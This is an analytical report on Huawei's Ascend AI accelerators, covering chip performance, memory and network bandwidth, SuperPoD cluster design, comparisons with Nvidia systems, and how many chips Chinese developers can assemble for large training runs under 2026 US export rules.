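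The 950PR has the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator with 1.56 PFLOPS* (2026) describes a card with 112 GB of memory, which uses the 28-core version of the chip. TrendForce relays a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second for it, below the 1.6 that Huawei announced. If all 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 were this version, they would equal about 305,000 H100s, a fifth fewer than the 380,000 that the announced speed implies.

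Figures for the older chips vary too. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an entry on a specifications site, gives the 910B 320 trillion FLOP/s. CSET implies an official maximum of 400 trillion, since it puts the 910B 80 trillion above the first 910. EvoKernel is a weak source, but Huawei sold several models of the 910B, so the two figures may both be right. For the 910C, Patel and colleagues' figures work out to 781 trillion BF16 FLOP/s per chip, based on 300,000 trillion for a 384-chip system. Lockwood lists SMIC as the maker of the 910C's dies, which conflicts with the teardowns that found TSMC silicon.

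The 960DT is not yet on sale, so its figures are targets. In September 2026 Huawei gave the chip's bandwidth as 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). A year earlier Xu had promised twice the 950's bandwidth, which would be 8 terabytes per second.

### What FP8 support changes

The 910C cannot do FP8 arithmetic, so a developer training on it would normally use BF16, at 781 trillion FLOP/s. A 950DT from the SuperPoD cabinet is 38% slower than that in BF16 but 18% faster in FP8, so the newer chip is an improvement for training only if the developer can make FP8 work.

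Few runs use FP8 for everything. Developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in a more precise format, and this quickly uses up the 950DT's advantage. If a fifth of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the chip's average peak is

1 / (0.8/919 + 0.2/486) ≈ 780 trillion FLOP/s

which is the same as the 910C's. Huawei offers its own 8-bit format, HiF8, as a way to use low precision more widely. Xu claimed precision close to that of a 16-bit format at the efficiency of FP8, but gave no training results to support it.

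Huawei's own projections don't show a faster chip either. Xu said that a system of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as the older system of 384 910Cs. The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 80% of the work of a 910C. This figure is only a rough guide to the chip's speed, because Xu did not say which model or number format he meant, and larger systems lose more time to communication. It suggests that the 950's main benefit is that Huawei can make far more of them from each wafer.

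The 910C does support INT8, which stores 8-bit whole numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an INT8 version of DeepSeek's R1 model had accuracy comparable to the official version's on 16 benchmarks. The paper's throughput figures imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second, twice the chip's BF16 speed. But these tests ran a finished model, whose parameters no longer change. In training, the adjustments to the parameters range from very large to very small. FP8 can cover much of that range because it spaces its values more finely near zero, whereas INT8 spaces them evenly and rounds many small adjustments to zero. The 910C's INT8 speed is therefore a poor guide to what it could do in pre-training.

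### When memory limits a chip

Before a chip can multiply numbers it has to fetch them from memory. The roofline model treats arithmetic and fetching as two processes running side by side, so that the slower one sets the pace:

time ≥ the larger of (FLOP / peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. If it performs fewer, it spends part of its time waiting for memory. At Huawei's announced FP8 speeds, the minimum is about 625 FLOP per byte for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT, compared with about 590 for the H100 and 625 for the B300.

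Generating text falls far below all of these thresholds. To produce one token for one user, a chip reads every active parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If each parameter takes up one byte, that is 2 FLOP per byte, and a 950DT would run at less than 1% of its peak speed. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Even so, speed often depends on bandwidth, and the 950DT has 2.5 times as much as the 950PR.

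Pre-training processes thousands of tokens at once. Multiplying data for 4,096 tokens by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of parameters takes 137 billion FLOP. If the chip reads both inputs in 8-bit form and writes the result in 16-bit form, it moves about 67 million bytes, so it performs 2,048 FLOP per byte moved. On a 950PR, the arithmetic would take at least 0.14 milliseconds and the memory traffic at least 0.04 milliseconds, so memory would not be the limit.

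Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the threshold because each expert receives only some of the tokens. Kimi K3 sends every token to 16 of its 896 experts, so 4,096 tokens give each expert about 73 on average. Counting only parameter reads, that is 146 FLOP per byte, which is below the threshold for either version of the 950. A 950PR would need at least 313 tokens per expert, or a pool of about 17,500 tokens. A 950DT would need 125 per expert, or a pool of 7,000. Training batches are large enough for this, but the tokens start out on many different chips, so the network has to bring them together.

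### The case for pre-training without HBM

This arithmetic supports an argument sometimes made against relying on controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM): generating text needs HBM but pre-training mostly does not, so China could build large training clusters from chips with cheaper memory. The obvious candidate is the 950PR, which is plentiful and uses LPDDR-like memory.

Developers have pre-trained many large models on the H100, which needs almost as many operations per byte as the 950PR. This is good evidence that the requirement is not an obstacle to pre-training on the 950PR. Memory capacity is not an obstacle either, since even the smaller 950PR has more memory than an H100 or the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

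Huawei nevertheless assigns the two versions different jobs. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage where a model reads a user's prompt. He assigned the 950DT to training and text generation because both need high memory and interconnect bandwidth. He repeated this distinction in September 2026, according to a Huawei press release carried by Media OutReach Newswire (2026). The 950PR was "primarily used for AI inference", while systems built from 950DTs were mainly for training and still in testing.

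The 950PR is suited to prefill, so it should also handle the large multiplications in pre-training reasonably well. Prefill, like training, processes many tokens at once, and its calculations closely resemble training's forward pass. But training also has to run a backward pass, store intermediate results and update the parameters. Some of these steps, along with the normalisation between a model's layers, do little arithmetic on each byte, and they would take two and a half times as long on a 950PR as on a 950DT.

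The penalty depends on how much of the training time such steps take. If they took 10% of the time on a 950DT, and everything else ran at the same speed on both chips, a 950PR would train at 87% of the 950DT's rate. If they took 30%, it would train at 69%. These shares are illustrative because nobody has published a measurement for either chip, but a loss of this size would still leave the 950PR useful for pre-training.

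How Huawei packages the chip may matter more. The Atlas 350 is a plug-in card. Lockwood lists 318 gigabytes per second for its direct links in a group of four cards, less than a sixth of what the chip's network ports can carry. Hundreds of thousands of these cards would make a poor training cluster, even with good memory. Xu said the 950PR would also come in SuperPoD servers, which have faster connections, but Huawei has not said how many chips it puts in each product.

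Reinforcement learning would still need other hardware. Cunningham notes that it spends most of its time generating answers, and the 950PR has too little bandwidth for that work. A developer could pre-train on 950PRs and keep the 950DTs or 910Cs for reinforcement learning, though no Chinese developer has announced such a plan. It is therefore safer to estimate the largest possible run from chips with HBM. A more optimistic estimate can include 950PRs, but it should give them less weight and count only those that Huawei installs in servers built for large clusters.

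### Do four Ascends equal one Nvidia B-series chip?

In a transcript of a private investor meeting that circulated online in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips as equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia B-series GPUs. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated him, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

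For running finished models, four to one is fair and perhaps a little pessimistic. Cunningham's model gives Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300, 2.9 to 3.3 times the throughput of a 950DT. Later figures from DeepSeek, which has released the software it uses to serve a model on Ascends, put one 950DT at 30% to 40% of a B200, the B300's predecessor, or a ratio of 2.5 to 3.3 to one, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

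Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training compute as a 910C or a 950DT. About half of that gap comes from the chips' specifications and the rest from assumptions about efficiency. He calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need 49 days for a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is consistent with each chip having a peak BF16 speed of 500 trillion FLOP/s and running at 22.5% of it, the top of the range he assumes for Ascend clusters. He estimates that 50,000 GB300s would need about five days, which implies that they run at 44% of their BF16 peak. The tenfold difference in time reflects the GB300's fivefold advantage in peak speed and twofold advantage in efficiency.

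The five-day figure is also consistent with a GB300 running in FP8 at 22% of its peak. The two chips would then be equally efficient, and the second factor of two would come from comparing FP8 on the GB300 with BF16 on the Ascend chip. Cunningham cites communication delays and failures on Ascend clusters, which favours the first explanation, but he calls the five-day figure theoretical and does not state its number format. The next table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

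| Ascend chip and format | GB300 format | Ascends per GB300 at equal efficiency | If Nvidia is 1.5 times as efficient | If Nvidia is twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, BF16 | BF16 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 910C, BF16 | FP8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| 950DT, BF16 | BF16 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 950DT, FP8 | FP8 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| 950DT, BF16 | FP8 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 20.6 |

The 910C is the only Ascend chip that comes near a ratio of four to one, and only if both chips train in BF16 and Nvidia's efficiency advantage is small. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, so the more relevant comparison for it is a GB300 in FP8 against either a 910C in BF16 or a 950DT in FP8. For those pairs, Cunningham's estimate of eight to ten is reasonable if Nvidia's systems are roughly one and a half times as efficient as Huawei's.

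His uncertainty is wider than the headline range. He allows 33 to 146 days for the Ascend run, depending on utilization and failures. If the GB300 run is held at five days, each Nvidia chip is equivalent to about seven to 29 Ascends. The 49-day estimate also doesn't use the 950DT's FP8 speed. At 919 trillion FLOP/s per chip and the same 22.5% efficiency, the 50,000 chips would finish in about 27 days.

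## How thousands of chips are wired into one training cluster

A training run that 50,000 950DT chips could finish in 27 days would take a single chip about 3,700 years. Chips that share a run must constantly exchange results, and they lose time waiting for one another. Communication takes more than 40% of training time on large clusters of conventional servers, according to the Huawei keynote in 杨's *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026). Designers limit this loss by keeping the heaviest traffic on the shortest and fastest links.

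### What the chips send each other

Developers usually split each training step, from the forward pass to the parameter update, across the chips in several ways at once.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer across a group of chips. Each chip produces a partial result, and the group must add these results together before the next calculation can start. Sequence parallelism splits a long text among chips, which then exchange intermediate data so that the attention mechanism can relate tokens in different parts of the text. Expert parallelism puts a model's experts on different chips, so each token's data travels to its chosen experts and the results travel back.

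Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive groups of chips, called stages. Each stage passes its activations, the output of its last layer, to the next. Data parallelism gives each of several groups of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, the adjustments each copy has calculated for its parameters, so the copies stay identical.

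These methods produce very different amounts of traffic. The table shows figures from *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on network design, for an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters.

| Type of parallelism | What travels | Data per transfer | Transfers | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | 360 MB | 4,992 | 52.9% |
| Sequence | Intermediate data for a long text | 180 or 360 MB | 6,656 | 44.1% |
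| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 1.5% |
| Data | Gradients | 712 MB | 64 | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | Activations between stages | 192 MB | 26 | 0.1% |

The transfer sizes fit a calculation from the size of the activations. If each token's activations consist of 12,288 two-byte numbers, 8,192 tokens take up 192 MB, the size of a pipeline transfer. To add up partial results of that size across n chips, each chip must send 2(n − 1)/n times that amount. With 16 chips, that comes to 360 MB, the size of a tensor transfer.

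This suggests that the figures are for one chip, which would send about 3.3 terabytes in total. Over a link of 1,000 GB per second, the tensor and sequence traffic would take a little over three seconds. At 100 GB per second, it would take more than 30 seconds, while the other three types together would take about one. Chips can save some of this time by calculating while they send, but tensor parallelism allows little overlap because the next calculation needs the sum of the chips' partial results. Tensor and sequence traffic therefore need the fast network. Pipeline and data traffic can use slower links between cabinets or halls, and perhaps between sites.

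Expert traffic is harder to place. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the paper's performance tests has only 16 experts, whereas Kimi K3 sends every token to 16 of its 896. A token's data may have to reach 16 chips in every expert layer, so expert traffic probably makes up much more than 1.5% of the total in newer models. Liao, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, adds in *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) that this traffic comes in bursts and depends on how much data the network can carry across the whole system at once.

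### CloudMatrix 384 and UnifiedBus

A supernode, which Huawei also calls a SuperPoD, is a group of chips joined by the fastest network in a cluster. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 CPUs. It fills 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches. Each computing rack holds four servers of eight chips, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for the system. One layer of switches connects the chips within a server, and another connects the servers.

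Each 910C can send about 400 GB per second to any other chip in the supernode, and all 384 can do so at the same time. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between chips in different servers than between chips in the same server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. Developers can therefore spread tensor or expert parallelism over many servers with little slowdown.

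This uniformity requires many optical parts and a lot of power. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, which convert electrical signals to light and back. They estimate that the system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack while delivering almost twice the BF16 speed.

The supernode's fast network uses UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for connecting processors, memory and switches. An Nvidia cluster typically uses one type of link between a processor and its accelerators, another between accelerators, and a third between servers. UnifiedBus replaces these with a single protocol and lets a chip read or write another chip's memory without going through a central processor. Liao says this cuts a round trip from tens of microseconds to around 100 nanoseconds. Light in a fibre travels about 20 metres in that time, so the figure can apply only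 to chips within about 10 metres of each other.

A common protocol removes the need to translate between formats, but distant links can still be slower or more crowded than near ones. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's current systems use separate conventional networks for some traffic, including traffic between CloudMatrix systems.

### The hierarchy of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as a system of up to 8,192 950DT chips. Giving every pair of chips full bandwidth at this scale would take an enormous number of switches, so Huawei uses a hierarchical network, which Liao and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper.

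The basic unit is a cabinet with eight boards of eight chips. Cables connect each chip to the seven others on its board and to the chip in the same position on each of the seven other boards, so data can reach any chip in the cabinet in at most two hops. Sixteen cabinets form a four-by-four grid of 1,024 chips, in which each cabinet has direct links to the three others in its row and the three in its column. Large switches connect eight of these grids, for a total of 8,192 chips. Each cabinet also has a 65th chip, which takes over if one of the 64 fails.

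The paper estimates that nearly 87% of the cables can be short copper ones. The design needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a network with equal bandwidth everywhere, which cuts the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%. These are Huawei's own estimates, but they explain why the company gave up the uniform bandwidth of CloudMatrix.

The largest Atlas 950 that Huawei has shown publicly, exhibited in July 2026, connected 1,024 chips rather than 8,192 (聯合新聞網, *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套*). *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, also gives 1,024 as the maximum for the 950 generation, but Liao writes that a supernode can hold more than 8,000. The product on sale probably has 1,024 chips and the design allows up to 8,192, since 1,024 chips make exactly one grid.

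### Injection bandwidth and system-wide bandwidth

Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second of network bandwidth for each 950DT. Epoch AI believes this counts both directions, which would leave 1 terabyte per second for sending data into the network, known as the chip's injection bandwidth. Liao's figure of 8 terabits per second per chip is the same speed in bits.

Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which all the chips in one half of a system can send data to the other half at once. In CloudMatrix, the 192 chips in one half could each send about 400 GB per second to the other half, the same as their injection bandwidth. In a hierarchical network, traffic between distant chips has to share fewer links, so each chip's share of the bisection bandwidth can be far lower than its injection bandwidth.

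Huawei has not published the Atlas 950's bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between a given pair of chips, but the 2025 paper allows a rough estimate. Each chip in that design has 72 network lanes, and 16 of them serve traffic leaving the cabinet. A cabinet of 64 chips thus has 1,024 outgoing lanes. Its direct links to six other cabinets use 128 lanes each, or 768 in total. That leaves at most 256 lanes for the switches between grids, or four per chip. If the Atlas 950 follows this design, each chip could send

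1,000 × 16/72 ≈ 222 GB/s out of its cabinet

1,000 × 4/72 ≈ 56 GB/s out of its grid

If half of an 8,192-chip system sent data to the other half, each chip would therefore get about 56 GB per second, less than 6% of its injection bandwidth and a seventh of what a 910C gets in CloudMatrix. Huawei may have changed the number of lanes in the finished product, so this is only an estimate of how large the gap could be.

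Liao gives a "full interconnect of 400 Tbps" for a supernode of more than 8,000 nodes but does not define the term. Divided among 8,192 chips, it would be only about 6 gigabytes per second each. He also gives a total memory bandwidth that works out to 0.8 terabytes per second per chip, a fifth of the 950DT's. Given that mismatch, relying on his network figure would be unwise.

Low bandwidth between distant chips may not slow training much if the software keeps tensor and sequence traffic between nearby chips. In simulations by Liao and colleagues, training with direct wiring inside cabinets ran at 93% to 96% of the speed of training on a network with equal bandwidth everywhere. For texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, doubling the lanes between cabinets from eight to 16 per chip made training only 0.44% faster. But these results come from Huawei's own simulator, and the mixture-of-experts models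 in the tests had no more than 32 experts. The results are weak evidence for a model like K3, which sends tokens to many more places.

### The Atlas 960

In September 2026 Huawei announced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with up to 4,096 chips. A year earlier, it had planned for 15,488. The new system's combined FP8 speed is 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点*. That is about the same as 8,192 950DTs at their announced speed. Huawei did not explain why it reduced the number of chips. One plausible reason is that each chip is twice as fast as a 950DT and has more memory, so fewer need to be linked together, and a smaller supernode is easier to build.

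The main change in the network is near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. High-speed signals fade quickly in copper, so the shorter copper path saves power and lets Huawei place cabinets farther apart. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) puts the number of modules at 40,000, but 48,000 fits the units' stated capacity better. At 7.2 terabits per second each, 5,500 units have the same capacity as 49,500 modules at 800 gigabits per second.

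### Why Nvidia's fast network is smaller

Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, where each can send 900 GB per second even when all 72 send at once. Each chip can send only 100 GB per second out of the rack, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heavy communication inside it.

| System | Chips on the fast network | GB/s each chip can send | GB/s per chip when one half sends to the other |
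|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 400 | About 400 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 announced; 1,024 shown | 1,000 | Unpublished; about 56 for 8,192 chips under the 2025 design |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 4,096; 15,488 on the 2025 roadmap | 1,100 on the 2025 roadmap | Unpublished |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 | 900 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Nvidia can keep its fast network small because its chips are powerful. By peak FP8 speed, a rack of 72 B300s equals about 390 of Huawei's 950DTs, which fill six cabinets. Work that stays within one Nvidia rack must therefore cross between Huawei cabinets. Copper doesn't reach far enough for all of these connections, so Huawei also has to use optics, which cost more and fail more often.

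In 2022 Nvidia announced a 256-chip version of its H100 system but never put it into production because, as Patel and colleagues recount, the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia now plans a 576-chip system for 2028. Google already joins 9,216 of its own accelerators in a layout where the speed of communication depends on the distance between chips, as in Huawei's hierarchy. The size of the fast network is therefore a poor measure of how advanced a system is.

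Huawei's slower chips also produce less data for the network to carry. If a 950DT has the estimated 56 GB per second of bandwidth between grids, it would have about 61 GB per second for every 10^15 FLOP/s of peak FP8 speed, compared with about 20 GB per second between racks for a B300. The Atlas 950 could therefore be competitive for traffic between grids, even though its raw bandwidth may be lower. It is more likely to fall behind on heavy traffic that Nvidia would keep within a rack.

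### Clusters of 256,000 chips and more

Developers build larger clusters by joining supernodes, usually with data or pipeline parallelism between them. The largest such clusters that Huawei claims are at very different stages of progress.

| System | Chips | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | Delivered; more than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, all versions | Up to 1,024 shown | In commercial use |
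| Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 950DTs for training | Size not stated | Under test |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 4,096 | Announced; first chips due in early 2027 |
| SuperCluster described in September 2026 | 256,000 | Being deployed and tested, according to Huawei |
| SuperCluster announced in 2025 | About 520,000 | Announced |
| Largest cluster the network design allows | 1 million | Design limit |

If every deployed CloudMatrix is full size, the thousand systems contain at least 384,000 910Cs. The systems belong to customers in telecommunications, finance, education, health care and other industries, so they don't form one large cluster. Many may be used only to run finished models.

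Huawei says that Atlas 950 systems are already in commercial use, but the training version was still under test in September 2026. Xu expected large-scale supply of that version to begin at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to the Media OutReach Newswire release. He called the test results "pretty good" and expected much more training on these systems from 2027. The 950DT chip has been available through Huawei's cloud service since August, but UDN reports that some recent orders for it won't arrive until the second half of 2027. UDN also describes the training systems as still under test. Neither source names a customer that has received a training system or a model trained on one.

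The claim of a 256,000-card cluster matters most for estimating the largest possible run. Liao said the cluster was for training foundation models, and that its size matched the models Chinese developers are planning and the power available at one campus. He expects six or seven Chinese developers to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years.

Huawei's supernodes have enough memory to hold models of roughly this size during training. In a common training setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, including its gradient and the running averages that guide its updates. A supernode of 1,024 950DTs with 96 GB each has room for about 6 trillion parameters, and one of 8,192 for about 49 trillion, before allowing for activations. A larger model can still train across several supernodes, but more of its traffic has to use the slower network between them.

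Huawei hasn't said in its release how many of the cluster's 256,000 cards are running or which version of the chip they use. Filling the cluster with 950DTs would take four-fifths of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei is unlikely to have had that many by September, when the chip had been out for only about a month. The cluster may include other Ascend chips, or Huawei may be filling it gradually. The 520,000-chip SuperCluster, equivalent to about 64 full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, would need more 950DTs than Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

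Huawei also claims that a million processors can work as one computer. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that a single UnifiedBus cluster can support that many AI processors. According to DoNews, a network with two layers of switches can connect up to 512,000 cards, and Huawei reaches a million by adding parallel networks. The million is therefore the number of chips the network could connect, and Huawei has not reported building a cluster of that size or completing a training run on one.

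## How many chips a single developer can gather

The chips for a million-processor cluster would have to come from many owners. Huawei sells its Ascend chips to telecom operators, internet companies, AI developers and firms that rent out computing power, and these buyers need chips to serve users as well as to train models. The size of the largest run depends on how many chips of one type a single developer can gather and dedicate to it for weeks or months.

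### Who buys the chips

Two state-owned telecom operators made the largest purchases on public record. China Mobile invited bids for 20,480 accelerators in September 2026 and for another 52,160 in November, according to Eastmoney's *运营商智算集采放量 超节点产业链加速扩容* (2026). iFeng's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reports that the company planned to buy the first batch from five server makers for 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan. That is about 570,000 yuan, or $85,000, per accelerator, including switches and storage.

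China Telecom opened its own tender in November, with a price ceiling of 25.8 billion yuan and a contract that runs to the end of 2027. Cnfol's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026) calls it the largest single purchase of supernodes by an operator. At China Mobile's price, the full 25.8 billion yuan would buy about 45,000 accelerators. Analysts cited in CFi.CN's *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026) consider telecom operators the core buyers of Ascend supernodes. If all the accelerators the two companies buy are Ascends, they would total about 118,000.

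Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are also large Huawei customers. Tom's Hardware reports that their orders contributed to Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, but the number of chips each company ordered is not public. They also divide their spending among suppliers. ByteDance reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 chips from the Shanghai designer Iluvatar CoreX to run models (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). It also buys from Cambricon and designs its own chips. Alibaba has its own chip designer, T-Head, and Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame.

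Combining chips from several makers adds little to the size of the largest possible run. The chips use different software, networks and number formats, and Cunningham notes that developers cannot simply join them into one tightly synchronised cluster. Chips from other makers can help indirectly by running experiments and serving users, so that a developer can reserve its Ascends for training.

| Owner or buyer | Chips | Status in late 2026 | Reported use |
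|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | More than 50,000 domestic chips, probably 910B-class | In operation | Training and running LongCat-2.0 |
| DeepSeek | About 16,000 Huawei chips | Allocated, according to the leaked transcript | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | At least 160,000 950DTs | Planned | Running models |
| China Mobile, two national tenders | 72,640 | Winning candidates named for the first; second open | Not stated |
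| China Telecom, November tender | About 45,000 at China Mobile's price | Open | Not stated |
| Z.ai | Unpublished; planned power of about 1 gigawatt | Partly in operation | Training GLM models |
| Huawei SuperCluster | 256,000 | Being deployed and tested, according to Huawei | Training |

*DeepSeek считает юани* (Pravda.ru, 2026) ranks China Mobile as the largest buyer of the Ascend 950, at 47 billion yuan, followed by ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek. The article does not give a source for its data, so it is weak evidence. Its figure for China Mobile is plausible, though, since the two national tenders would cost about 41 billion yuan at the first batch's price. The top three buyers account for 112.8 billion yuan. If China Telecom's share is its 25.8 billion yuan tender, ByteDance's would be about 40 billion, enough for 70,000 accelerators at China Mobile's price.

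### DeepSeek's present chips and its Inner Mongolia site

DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips are probably busy serving users. Cunningham estimates that the company's API and business customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, including input tokens. The chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they mostly ran the larger V4 Pro. The chips could therefore handle current demand and much of the company's post-training, but would have little capacity left for a long pre-training run.

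The planned site in Inner Mongolia would have at least ten times as many chips. Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek would install 160,000 or more 950DTs there to run its models, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* The company had explored training on Huawei processors but still relied on Nvidia for training and had no current plan to train on the 950DT. The report therefore does not support counting the site as a 160,000-chip training cluster.

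DeepSeek could change its mind, but the network might not suit a single large run. *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Huawei are working on a 128-chip supernode for the 950. The system that Huawei exhibited is eight times as large, with 1,024 chips. UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力* (2026) describes their joint design as a way to process long texts quickly and cheaply, with room to expand to clusters of tens of thousands of chips. The site's layout is not public. If DeepSeek built the site from 128-chip units with slow links between them, the company would need new switches and cables before it could train a very large model there efficiently.

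DeepSeek's funding is also uncertain. At China Mobile's price, 160,000 accelerators would cost about 91 billion yuan, or nearly $14 billion, and DeepSeek was still in talks to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure. An order that large would also put DeepSeek first in the Pravda.ru ranking instead of fourth. The ranking may count only signed contracts, or DeepSeek may pay much less per chip. Either way, 160,000 is better understood as a target than as the number of chips DeepSeek already has.

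Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has a site more clearly intended for training. According to UDN, Bloomberg reported in July that the company had built a data centre for domestic chips with a planned power of about 1 gigawatt and was using the finished part to train its GLM models. Neither the number of chips nor their maker is public, so the site could hold the largest domestic training cluster or only a small fraction of its planned capacity.

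### Two clusters and one year's production

DeepSeek's plan alone would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates will be made in 2026. Adding the 256,000-card SuperCluster brings the total to 416,000, which is 30% more than the year's estimated output, without counting any chips for operators or internet companies.

The production estimate is the best supported of these figures. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Bloomberg's sources also expected 2026 output to be in the "low hundreds of thousands". Completing both clusters in 2026 and supplying everyone else would probably take well over 500,000 chips.

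The schedules are easier to doubt. DeepSeek's order may take more than a year to fill, so most of its 160,000 chips would be made in 2027 or later. Huawei was still deploying the SuperCluster in September, and the 950DT clusters known to be in service that autumn were far smaller. One in Shanghai has room for up to 1,024 chips, and another in the southern city of Shantou cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At China Mobile's price, that sum would buy at most 1,750 chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud also rents out Ascend 950 systems in units of 1,024.

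The finished SuperCluster will probably have 256,000 chips, a size it will reach over 2027, unless Huawei fills part of it with other Ascends. 黃 reports in *彭博︰DeepSeek擬部署逾16萬顆華為AI晶片 為新數據中心提供算力* that a person familiar with Huawei's production told Bloomberg that China might have several clusters comparable to DeepSeek's by the time DeepSeek's site opens. That is possible if output grows quickly, but several such clusters would need at least twice the 2026 supply of 950DTs.

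### The November 2026 rules and the delivery queue

Until late 2026, Chinese developers could avoid some of this shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. AI钦天监 relays reports that Tencent leased about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American cloud company Oracle, in a five-year deal worth about $7 billion, and that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of such chips.

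Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may redirect up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. At China Mobile's price, 15 billion yuan would buy about 26,000 accelerators. Some of the redirected money will go to Enflame, but Huawei is likely to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier.

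Domestic chips would replace the lost training capacity slowly. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Ascends per GB300, ByteDance would need 290,000 to 360,000 950DTs to replace its 36,000 Nvidia chips. The actual number would be somewhat lower because the B200 is older than the GB300, but it would still be close to all the 950DTs Huawei made in 2026.

The rules also affect supply. TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers after the US closed a route that had let them use TSMC's factories without individual licences. Designers that lose access to TSMC have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers or use older processes.

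Companies that turned to Ascend in the two months before UDN's report must wait about a year for the 950DT, with deliveries in the second half of 2027. Huawei had already raised the chip's price by 60% before the rules came out, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. A developer that joined the queue in November 2026 would be unlikely to start a large run on its own 950DTs before late 2027.

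Some customers may wait less than others. The suppliers in China Mobile's first batch offered delivery within 30 days. This contract term doesn't prove that the chips arrived on time, but it suggests that the server makers had stock or a firm allocation from Huawei. Customers who ordered early, especially large state-owned ones, may get most of the chips made in the first half of 2027.

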